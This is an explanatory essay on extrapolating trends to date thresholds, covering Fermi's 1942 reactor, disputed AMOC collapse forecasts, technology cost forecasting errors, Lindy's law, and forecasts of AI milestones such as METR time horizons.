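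The American standards agency, NIST, plans to deprecate RSA after 2030 and disallow it after 2035, a few years before Sevilla and Riedel's date. But the threshold for breaking some of the replacement ciphers may also move. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Now It Can Be Told* that an AI system at Anthropic discovered a quantum algorithm for the mathematical problems that several of them rely on. The algorithm is too slow to be practical, even on a large quantum computer, but experts had believed that none nearly as fast existed.

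### Measuring results or measuring hardware

Better algorithms also lowered the computing speed needed to beat the world chess champion. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the champion, Vladimir Kramnik, on a desktop computer that examined about 8 million positions a second, one twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. A forecaster who assumed that desktop computers had to match Deep Blue's 200 million, and that their speed doubled every 18 months, would have expected the win about seven years later. Forecasts based on ratings avoid this problem because a program's rating rises whether its speed or its software improves, while the champion's rating hardly changes. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling in other areas of AI too.

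Brent had a similar advantage with factoring, since the number of digits in the record reflects every improvement, whatever its source. Forecasters of quantum code-breaking have no such series. *Is RSA broken?* gives 21 as the largest number anyone has factored by running Shor's algorithm on a quantum computer. These forecasters have to extrapolate the hardware and estimate separately how much of it code-breaking will require, and a new algorithm can suddenly make that estimate wrong.

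## Can a threshold be dated when its position is not known beforehand?

Forecasters of quantum code-breaking can only estimate their threshold from designs on paper. But some physical systems change in known ways as they approach a threshold. These changes are called precursors, and measuring them can show how far the system is from the threshold. Reactor builders have relied on a precursor since 1942. Climate scientists have tried to use a similar one to date the collapse of a major system of Atlantic currents, but they disagree about whether it can give a date.

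### Counting neutrons below the threshold

A nuclear chain reaction depends on the multiplication factor, $k$, the average number of new fissions each fission causes. At $k = 1$, each generation of neutrons is as large as the last, and the reaction sustains itself. *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)*, part of a US Department of Energy training handbook, calls this state critical.

Uranium always emits a few neutrons, because some of its atoms split spontaneously. Suppose this source adds $S$ neutrons per generation. They lead to $kS$ neutrons in the next generation, $k^2S$ in the one after, and so on. If $k$ is below 1, the total settles at

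$$N = S\,(1 + k + k^2 + \dots) = \frac{S}{1-k}.$$

The handbook's example in *Subcritical Multiplication Factor* has a source of 100 neutrons per generation, which produces a steady 250 when $k$ is 0.6. Suppose each layer of fuel raises $k$ by 0.1.

| $k$ | Neutrons per source neutron | Inverse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
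| 1.0 | No limit | 0 |

Adding two layers raises the neutron count from 2 to 3.3, and it is hard to tell from those numbers when the count will run away. But the inverse of the count has fallen by 0.1 with each layer, from 0.5 to 0.3, and a straight line through those points reaches zero after three more layers.

The method works even if the source strength is unknown. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* explains that operators take a reference count before they start and divide it by each later count. The source strength cancels, and the ratio still reaches zero at $k = 1$.

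### The pile of 1942

Enrico Fermi's group used this method in Chicago to build the first reactor, a stack of graphite blocks containing lumps of uranium and uranium oxide. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes the work. Smaller experiments had shown that $k$ would be about 1.04 in an infinitely large stack of the main type. A real stack loses neutrons through its surface, so it had to be large enough to limit these losses. The group planned a rough sphere and built it inside a tent of balloon fabric so that they could pump out the air if $k$ was too low.

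Every night Fermi's team left an indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. This reading, $A$, would rise anyway as they added uranium. In theory, if an infinitely large pile had a $k$ of exactly 1, $A$ would grow in proportion to the square of the pile's effective radius, $R$. Fermi therefore tracked $R^2/A$, which would stay constant if that $k$ was 1 but fall to zero at the critical size if it was above 1. Each forecast in the last column below comes from extending a straight line through the values in that row and the one above it.

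| Layers built | Foil reading, $A$ | $R^2/A$ | Straight-line forecast of the critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49.5 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 | 52.9 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55.6 |

Fermi drew a curve through all the measurements and put the critical point at about the 56th layer. The first straight-line forecast was more than eight layers too early, and the last was within half a layer. An early forecast is safer here than a late one. The forecasts were early partly because each new layer added less to the effective radius, about 7 cm at first and 4 cm near the end.

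The group stopped at the 57th layer, with the sphere unfinished and $k$ at about 1.0006. Their earlier experiments had underestimated $k$ by only 0.003 or 0.004, but Fermi's figures imply that a forecast from those experiments alone would have put the critical radius at about 367 cm instead of 355 cm, and so predicted criticality roughly three layers too late.

The builders used measurements to predict which layer would let the pile sustain a reaction, but they chose the day themselves. According to *Computations Forecast Success*, they added the last layer on 1 December. Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson took more readings and were certain that the pile would sustain a reaction once they withdrew the control rods. They locked the rods and waited for Fermi, who started the reactor the next day.

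Crossing the threshold by a small amount was also fairly safe. Long before the critical layer, the group had inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and removed them only once a day to check progress. Any one strip could stop the reaction. With all of them out, the intensity took about a minute to double, because a small share of fission neutrons emerge after a delay.

### When the neutron count gives no warning

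A badly placed counter can hide the approach to the threshold. Suppose that at $k = 0.5$ it registers 100 neutrons, 90 straight from the source and 10 from the pile. When $k$ reaches 0.9, the pile's contribution has grown fivefold to 50, but the total is still only 140. The inverse of the count has fallen by less than a third, and extrapolating it in a straight line would put the threshold far beyond its true position.

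Perhaps more often, nobody is measuring. If a worker drains uranium solution into a tank of a different shape, fewer neutrons may escape, and $k$ can pass 1 before anyone takes a reading. *A Review of Criticality Accidents 2000 Revision* (2000) covers 60 accidental bursts of power, 22 of them in plants that process nuclear material. According to the review, as quoted on NANOG, a mailing list for network engineers, all 22 had several causes, and equipment failure played a minor part or none. That suggests the accidents resulted from how people handled the material rather than from the physics or the instruments.

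Experimenters had accidents too. At Oak Ridge in 1968, a uranium solution unexpectedly became critical during a routine series of criticality experiments, according to *Criticality Accidents*. Such accidents have since become very rare. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) dates the last reported one to 1999 and attributes the decline to safety standards, sturdier designs and more formal procedures.

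### A date for the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. It also brings salt, which makes the northern water denser and helps it sink. If the circulation weakens, less salt arrives, less water sinks and the circulation weakens further. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) considers this feedback a plausible way for the AMOC to collapse. The collapse would have a tipping point, a threshold beyond which the system moves to a different stable state and stays there even if earlier conditions return. The position of this threshold is a physical property of the ocean and is unknown, unlike the 1.5 °C limit, which governments agreed on.

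The proposed precursor is critical slowing down. A system nearing a tipping point behaves like a ball in a bowl that is getting shallower. After each push, the ball takes longer to roll back. Its successive positions become more alike, which raises the autocorrelation, and random pushes carry it further from the middle, which raises the variance. Fermi's pile slowed down in the same way, and with one control strip a centimetre from its critical position, the neutron count took about four hours to settle.

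In the simplest mathematical model of a tipping point, the fold, the speed of recovery is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold. The variance is inversely proportional to the speed of recovery. If $D$ is the distance, $V$ is the variance and the subscript 0 marks their original values, then

$$\frac{D}{D_0} = \left(\frac{V_0}{V}\right)^2.$$

The right-hand side plays the same part as the inverse neutron count. If the distance shrinks at a constant rate from year $t_0$, the right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero in the year

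$$t_c = t_0 + \frac{t - t_0}{1 - (V_0/V)^2},$$

where $t$ is the year of the measurement.

In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) applied this model to the AMOC. Continuous direct measurements go back only to 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 in a region south of Greenland, where a weaker circulation should leave the water cooler. They subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming. Both variance and autocorrelation had risen beyond their normal range by about 1970. Using their simpler method, which follows the variance as in the formula above, they estimated that the approach to the threshold began in 1924 and would end in 2057.

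That fit implies the variance would have doubled by 2024. If the variance had risen by only half, the same formula would give a date of 2104, and if it had risen by a quarter, 2202. The date is therefore very sensitive to a quantity that is hard to measure.

Their main method fits the whole model to the data at once and gives 2065, with a 95% range of 2037 to 2109. They got the range by simulating 1,000 temperature records from the fitted model and estimating the date from each. The result was surprising because, as *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes, the IPCC had found no abrupt collapse before 2100 in any of the latest generation of climate models, although it had lowered its confidence in that finding.

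The estimated range for the collapse has changed between versions. The preprint by Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gave 2034–2128, and the journal article originally gave 2025–2095, so a summary from the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) warned of a possible collapse at any time from 2025. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2024), in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*, then reported a coding error that had shifted the best estimate by eight years. A choice about the data matters much more, since subtracting the global average once instead of twice moved the estimate from 2065 to 2123.

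### The case against the date

In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (2024), Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues tested three dating methods on simulated data from a system that cannot tip. They gave the system a downward trend and random disturbances that became more persistent over time. The Ditlevsens' main method produced a date in every run. A method based on autocorrelation correctly gave no date in only about a quarter of the runs, and a third method, designed to cope with changing disturbances, did so in about half. All three methods assume that the system is moving towards or away from a tipping point, so they can produce a date from chance variation.

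The rise in variance is also partly an artefact. Ships took few measurements in the 19th century, and the dataset the Ditlevsens used fills the gaps with values close to the average, which hides some of the early swings, so the recorded variance increased as coverage improved. Using other datasets and other temperature patterns that may track the AMOC, Ben-Yami and colleagues estimated some tipping dates beyond the year 4700. When they allowed for the uncertainty in the data, the estimates ranged from 2050 to never.

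In a follow-up, *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*, Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026) replaced the fold model with a slightly more general equation that allows a tipping point but does not require one. The new equation fitted the temperature record at least as well, and in it the circulation weakened smoothly without collapsing. When they applied the Ditlevsens' method to data simulated from this equation, the method typically dated a collapse to the middle of this century.

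They also checked whether the 95% ranges contain the true date 95% of the time. In one test, with a simulated collapse in 3924, the original code's ranges almost never contained it, and an improved version's ranges contained it 45% of the time. The test used settings far from the Ditlevsens' best fit, and near that fit the problem seemed to disappear. But the ranges were also unreliable for a simulated collapse in 2174, a much closer date.

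The range was narrow largely because the Ditlevsens had added a penalty to keep one parameter from getting too small. Without it, their data and model give a range of 2042 to 2834, or to 5108 with the improved code. The early end hardly changes, so within this model a collapse in the 2040s remains possible, but there is little reason to expect one by 2109.

The critics take the danger seriously. Niklas Boers, a co-author of both papers, reported warning signs in the AMOC in 2021, and Ben-Yami and colleagues still consider the slowing of its recovery statistically significant. They accept it as evidence that the circulation has become less stable, which is a weaker claim than predicting when it will collapse. The Ditlevsens had acknowledged that the uncertainty would be larger if their model was not approximately correct, and the critics' main achievement was to show how much larger.

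### Why the pile was easier to forecast

The neutron formula follows from adding up generations and holds at any distance below the threshold. The square-root rule for a fold holds only close to the tipping point, and whether the AMOC is that close is disputed. The AMOC's tipping point may not even be a fold. Lohmann describes simple ocean models with another kind of tipping point, where the speed of recovery falls in proportion to the remaining distance. Under that rule, a doubling of variance by 2024 would mean that the circulation was only halfway to the tipping point, and the estimated tipping date would be 2124 instead of 2057.

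Reactor operators can also repeat the approach and check the forecast. Lohmann calls climate tipping a "zero-shot" problem because there are no earlier collapses under human influence to test a method on. Researchers have tested their methods on ancient climate shifts instead. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) reports an excellent prediction, from sediment data, of the shift to a colder climate about 34 million years ago. In *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* (2012), Lenton, Livina and colleagues found clear slowing before an abrupt warming at the end of the last ice age. These results support the theory, but the researchers already knew that the climate had tipped, so such tests cannot show how often the same signal appears when no tipping follows.

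Measurement is another difficulty. Fermi's group could put a foil where the neutrons were densest and read it the next morning. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic* cites an estimate that detecting a decline in the AMOC takes 29 to 67 years of direct monitoring, so the record that began in 2004 will be long enough sometime between 2033 and 2071. Detecting precursors may take far longer. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found up to 250 years of warning in a full climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. Temperature records have also led to opposite conclusions in two papers published 18 months apart, *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) and *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic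 Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026).

Some researchers are therefore looking for precursors tied to the mechanism of collapse. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) proposes tracking how much fresh water the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, which reached a minimum before a simulated collapse. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) reports another simulation, in which the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. A jump like that would be much easier to see than a change in variance. But nobody has seen either signal precede a collapse outside a simulation.

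The largest difference may be that Fermi's group could control its approach to the threshold. It could add one layer, wait for the count to settle, and push in a strip if it disliked the result. Nobody can hold greenhouse gases steady while the deep ocean adjusts and the statistics improve. In a simulation of a fold that changes quickly, Lohmann found that the variance rose sharply only after the system had passed its tipping point.

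## How large are the errors in extrapolated dates, and how long do trends last?

There is only one Atlantic circulation, so nobody can count how often forecasts of its collapse come true. Technology costs are easier to study because dozens of products have records going back decades. Researchers can forecast the later part of each record from the earlier part and measure the error.

### Forecasting costs that are already known

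Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend extrapolation on past cost data for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and Japanese beer. Starting from a past date, they averaged the previous five yearly changes in the logarithm of the cost and projected the cost up to 20 years ahead at that average rate. They repeated this from each later year, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

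Their model is a random walk with drift. The drift is the average yearly change, and each year also brings a random shock that never wears off. If a shortage raises a price by 10%, the next year's fall starts from the higher price. (Fitting a line through all the data assumes instead that the price will soon return to the line.) If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right),$$

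where $\tau$ is the number of years ahead, $m$ is the number of past yearly changes behind the forecast, and $\sigma$ is the typical size of a yearly shock in natural logarithms.

The first term, $\sigma^2\tau$, comes from future shocks. These partly cancel, so the typical error they cause takes four years to reach double its one-year size. The second term, $\sigma^2\tau^2/m$, comes from estimating the growth rate from a few noisy years. A wrong rate adds the same error every year, so this error reaches double its one-year size after two years. The two terms are equal when $\tau = m$, so when a forecast looks further ahead than the data reach back, a wrong growth rate typically causes more error than future shocks do.

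The actual errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large, probably because shocks are correlated, so one bad year tends to follow another. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with one extra number, the same for every technology, the model fitted well. Longer records also gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. In forecasts of more than 11 years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than predicted.

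These results probably make the method look slightly better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They made that choice using the complete records, which a forecaster at the time would not have had.

### From an error in the cost to an error in the date

Dividing the error in a quantity by its yearly growth gives the error in the date. If $\mu$ is the yearly growth in natural logarithms, the standard deviation of the crossing date is roughly

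$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}.$$

Suppose again that a quantity doubles every two years and the threshold is eight times today's level. If yearly shocks to the quantity's natural logarithm have a standard deviation of 0.2, it grows by between 16% and 73% in about two years out of three. If the forecaster knows the growth rate exactly, the mean crossing time is six years, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 years. Estimating the rate from six years of data raises the standard deviation to about 2 years. The table also gives the standard deviation for more distant thresholds.

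| Expected wait | Growth rate known exactly | Estimated from 20 years of data | Estimated from 6 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years (8 times today's level) | 1.4 years | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 10 years (32 times) | 1.8 years | 2.2 years | 3.0 years |
| 20 years (1,024 times) | 2.6 years | 3.7 years | 5.4 years |

If shocks are correlated as they are in technology costs, all these figures rise by about 40%, so the 2 years in the top row become nearly 3. When the growth rate comes from six years of data, a rate one standard error too high or too low moves the six-year crossing to 4.9 or 7.8 years, so late crossings tend to miss the predicted date by more than early ones.

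Faster trends do not necessarily give more precise dates. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, and the uncertainty in a date depends on the ratio of the size of the shocks to the rate of improvement. By their fitted line, the date of a crossing expected in six years would have a standard deviation of two to three years for most of the technologies, fast or slow, even if the forecaster knew the growth rate exactly.

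Solar panel prices fell by an average of 10% a year, but their yearly shocks were about 15%, unusually large for that rate of decline. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival technology that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and whose price stayed constant. On the central forecast, solar becomes cheaper than the rival in about 2024, but their formula gives a 28% chance that solar would still be more expensive in 2030.

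### Experts against formulas

A formula uses only past data, whereas an expert may know about a new manufacturing process or a coming law. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested whether such knowledge makes forecasts more accurate. They compared the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies with earlier forecasts from expert surveys and from four statistical methods.

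The statistical methods' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the statistical methods' central estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies. Both kinds of forecast were too cautious, with central estimates above the actual cost for five of the six. Meng and her colleagues warned against generalising, because the forecasts looked at most ten years ahead and the technologies were few and related. One favourable decade for clean energy could make every forecast look too cautious. Berkeley Lab estimated, for example, that in the late 2010s the cost of onshore wind power fell two to four times as much with each doubling of production as it had over the long run.

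Experts may also hesitate to make forecasts that the data support. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that anyone who forecast an 80% fall in cost over ten years would risk ridicule, although the cost of solar had fallen that much. But experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

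Experts seem to do better when they judge the technology itself. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising. The researchers then look up how quickly the costs of similar technologies have fallen. In tests on wind and two kinds of solar power, the method's ranges overlapped well with actual costs.

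Statistical methods either extend the cost trend over time, as Farmer and Lafond did, or use Wright's law, by which the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting rules on 62 technologies and found Wright's law the most accurate. Its advantage is small because production usually grows exponentially, in which case the two methods give nearly the same forecast, as *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) explains. To get a date from Wright's law, a forecaster also has to predict production. The law is more useful for estimating how much sooner a technology would reach a given price if governments paid for more factories, provided that production is what lowers the cost.

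### Solar forecasts that kept levelling off

The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *World Energy Outlook 2012* (2012) reports that solar generation grew by 42% a year from 2000 to 2010. Its central scenario has generation rising from 32 terawatt-hours in 2010 to 332 in 2020 and 846 in 2035. That is an average increase of 30 terawatt-hours a year in the first decade and 34 a year afterwards, so growth switches almost immediately from exponential to nearly linear. Energy Matters' *Solar PV To Grow 26-Fold By 2035 (Maybe More)* (2012) gives the corresponding capacity in 2035 as just over 600 gigawatts (GW). TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that in 2025 the IEA expected the world to install almost that much in a single year.

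The 2018 edition had the same problem. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports that yearly installations fall to 90 GW by 2035 in that edition's central scenario. The world had installed 97 GW in 2017. The IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* considered what would happen if installations kept growing by 27% a year, and doubted that they could. Growth at that pace gives about 656 GW in 2025, roughly 10% more than the IEA's own figure for that year, while the central scenario was too low by a factor of about six.

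The IEA can reply that its scenarios were not forecasts. IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2018* (2018) states that it "does not aim to forecast the future". In the foreword to IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2010* (2010), the agency's director wrote that more policies would surely follow but that the agency had not tried to guess them. On this reading, the scenarios were conditional, like the warnings about weekly air crashes, and the condition that no further policies would follow did not hold.

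That is only a partial defence. Koomey points out in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that solar panels get 20–25% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, so installations should keep growing even if policy doesn't change. The IEA also had to keep raising the numbers it did call forecasts. Its 2021 forecast for new wind and solar capacity that year was nearly 40% higher than its May 2020 forecast, according to Carbon Brief's *Exceptional new normal* (2021), though part of the increase was because the IEA had wrongly expected the pandemic to hit the industry hard.

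Extrapolating exponential growth can also go wrong. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for 30 years and calculated that, if this continued, it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. Solar will not reach that share by then. In 2024 all renewables together generated a third of the world's electricity, according to pv magazine, and electricity accounts for only about 40% of energy use, so all renewable electricity, including solar, supplied roughly 13% of the world's energy. Farmer and Lafond gave no error range for their calculation and warned that production strays from an exponential more than cost does.

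The IEA's 2025 outlook includes another scenario in which yearly solar installations stay flat, at about 540 GW until 2035, mainly because electricity grids struggle to absorb more. This one could still be right despite the IEA's past errors, since anyone who forecasts a levelling off every year will eventually be right.

### The age of a trend as a guide

The formula for errors in the date assumes that the trend continues. In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, considered how long to expect a trend to last. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but argues that this is little help in predicting when, and that critics tend to expect it just when they happen to be looking. Besides solar power, he cites the United Nations' projections of birth rates, which repeatedly showed falling rates levelling off in countries where they went on falling at the same pace.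 He picked these examples because they failed, so they don't show how often forecasts of a slowdown fail. Some are right, as when Moore predicted in 1975 that the doubling of chip components would slow down.

For a trend whose causes are unknown, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He compares this to coming across a geyser with a sign showing the time since its last eruption. An eruption within the next hour is quite likely if the last one was ten minutes ago, but would be an extraordinary coincidence if it was 100,000 years ago.

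The mathematics follows from assuming that the observer arrives at a random point in the trend's life. Suppose the trend is $a$ years old. It will last less than $r$ more years only if more than $a/(a+r)$ of its life is already over, so

$$P(\text{the trend lasts at least } r \text{ more years}) = \frac{a}{a+r}.$$

The chance is one half when $r$ equals $a$, so the trend's median remaining life equals its present age. The mean is infinite because the chance of very long survival falls too slowly as $r$ grows.

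Alexander applies the rule to AI's "scaling era", in which companies made models better largely by making them bigger. Most people date its start to 2019, so the trend was then seven years old. The rule gives a median of seven more years and a 2/9, or 22%, chance that the trend ends within two. But the rule is very imprecise. The middle half of its predictions runs from a little over two more years to 21.

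Under the rule, a seven-year-old trend that needs six more years to reach its threshold has only a 54% chance of lasting that long, while a 30-year-old trend has an 83% chance of lasting the same six years. The standard deviation of about two years calculated above applies only if the trend lasts until the crossing. If it doesn't, the crossing may come much later, much earlier or never.

Each of the rule's assumptions can fail:

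- People do not start to study a trend at a random time. They may notice it because it has just become spectacular, or because it is already faltering.
- Someone has to decide when the trend began. Dating AI's rapid progress from 2017, as Alexander also considers, lowers the chance of an end within two years from 22% to 18%.
- The rule treats all time scales alike, so it is wrong wherever something sets a typical lifetime.
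- It covers any change of course, and a change may be small or temporary. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, found that countries typically go through long periods of fairly steady growth, interrupted by sudden bursts.

Still, the rule helps check forecasts that a trend is about to end. By 2012 solar energy had been growing exponentially for about 29 years, so under the rule the chance of that growth stopping within a year was one in 30. Anyone forecasting that growth would level off almost immediately needed a strong reason.

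### Limits that forecasters can calculate

One reply to Alexander is that few trends are complete mysteries, and that a known physical or economic limit is a better guide to when a trend will end than the trend's age. In 1965 aircraft speed records had been rising for 62 years, so the rule gave a median of 62 more, but they stopped rising after 11. Alexander agrees that the best forecasts come from understanding the process, and says that a good engineer and a good economist could have foreseen the end of the speed records. In an epidemic, forecasters can use estimates of how fast the disease spreads and how many people it can still infect to work out roughly when it will slow.

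The price of electricity from coal has a limit of this kind, set by the cost of fuel. Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of building coal plants fell for decades before the trend reversed around 1980. But fuel makes up about 40% of the total cost, and apart from fluctuations, the price of coal has stayed flat for 150 years. Even if the plants cost nothing to build or run, the electricity would still cost about 40% as much as it does now. Typical plants turn about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, and doubling that efficiency, which would be a major achievement, would only lower the floor to about 20% of the current cost. Solar panels, by contrast, halved in price about every seven years. A forecaster can work out coal's price floor without knowing how long plant costs had been falling.

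Alexander therefore asks anyone who says AI will never reach some dangerous level to offer a model of what drives progress or explain why the default rule doesn't apply. That seems reasonable, but the same demand applies to people who predict a date. Under the default rule, a seven-year-old trend has only even odds of lasting another seven years, so a confident prediction of a date further away than that also needs a model.

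A model can be wrong about the limit as well. The IEA gave two economic reasons for doubting that solar power would keep growing exponentially. Panels all produce electricity in the middle of the day, so each new one is worth less, and the policy goals of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India together required only about 70 GW a year. The falling value of new panels is a real problem, although it had not stopped growth by 2025. The policy goals were a poor guide to the limit, because governments raised them as solar power got cheaper. In 2008 China set a target of 1.8 GW for 2020, and by the end of 2016 it had raised that target to 105 GW.

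## How have trend forecasts of AI milestones done so far?

Forecasters have used trends to predict when AI milestones will arrive since at least the 1980s, so some of the predicted dates have already passed. The first forecasters used the human brain's computing speed as their threshold, and expected human-level AI at about the time computers reached it.

### The computing power of the brain

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10 trillion operations a second, a figure he scaled up from the computing needed to do the job of the retina. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

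The hardware arrived earlier than Moravec predicted. In 2008 the Roadrunner supercomputer performed about 1,000 trillion operations a second and cost roughly $100 million, so $10 million bought about ten times the computing power Moravec had called for. A $700 graphics card passed 10 trillion operations a second in 2017. Human-level AI had not arrived by either date. Moravec had allowed for a delay, expecting robots with human intelligence to become common within 50 years, but his hardware dates were little help in predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

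Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a more careful forecast based on the brain in a 2020 draft report. A fast computer is no use without a program, so she estimated how much computation it would take to train one. Her lowest estimate was $10^{24}$ operations, which is what a brain performing $10^{15}$ operations a second would do in a billion seconds, or 32 years. Her highest was about $10^{41}$, the number performed by all our ancestors' nervous systems over evolution. Weighting these and four estimates in between gave her a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In 2022 she moved the median to about 2040.

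Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, objected in 2021 that an AI need not use computing the way a brain does. He pointed out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would expect human-level AI as soon as computers could draw 20 watts. The amount of computing an AI needs depends on what its designers know, much as the engine power needed for flight depended on the rest of the aircraft.

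A 2026 retrospective found most of Cotra's inputs roughly right, except for how fast better algorithms reduce the computing needed. Cotra assumed that this requirement would halve every two to three years. The only study available in 2020, which covered image recognition, found that it halved every 16 months. The research group Epoch AI later estimated about eight months for language models.

The error matters because the rates add up. Cotra had computing halve in price every two and a half years and spending on the largest training run double about every two. With algorithms at two and a half years, the total is

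$$\frac{1}{2.5} + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2.5} = 1.3 \text{ doublings a year},$$

and with algorithms at eight months it is 2.4. That nearly halves the wait for any given threshold. But Cotra's lowest and highest estimates are 56 doublings apart, which would take 23 years to cover even at the faster pace, so placing the threshold was still the larger problem.

### Timing people to measure AI

METR's time horizon avoids the brain altogether. METR gave a set of mostly software tasks to skilled professionals and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR then gave the same tasks to AI systems and recorded how often each system succeeded. If $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, METR fits the curve

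$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t,$$

where $\alpha$ is higher for a more capable system and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two sides are zero when $p$ is one half, so the 50% time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

The 50% success rate that defines a model's time horizon mostly reflects a mixture of easy and hard tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

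This procedure does not force the trend to be exponential. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the systems' release dates are not used to estimate their time horizons. METR plotted time horizons against release dates and found that the horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. In March 2025 it predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

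The best system at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 7.6 doublings longer, so a trend of doubling every seven months reaches it in about August 2029. The table compares that trend with METR's later measurements.

| System | Released | Seven-month trend | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.4 hours | 2.3 hours |
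| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2 hours | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.6 hours | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | By November 2026 | At most 6.7 hours | About a working week |

The last figure comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites a report in The Information and gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months. The trend was already steepening in August 2025, when Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

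METR's forecast therefore looks too cautious, at least as a forecast of the time horizon METR measures. A working month is only two doublings longer than a working week. At 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon would reach a working month in mid-2027. Even at the old pace, it would get there in early 2028, two years before the deadline.

People who knew about the steepening still allowed too little for it. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 in case the faster pace continued. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called her forecasts for software much too conservative. November's figure of about 40 hours is at her 80th percentile, which is clearly on the high side but well within a reasonable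 range for one forecast.

### How far the ruler reaches

METR is running out of tasks hard enough to test the latest AI systems. In January 2026, it expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The latest systems still failed few of them, and no task takes longer than 30 hours. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

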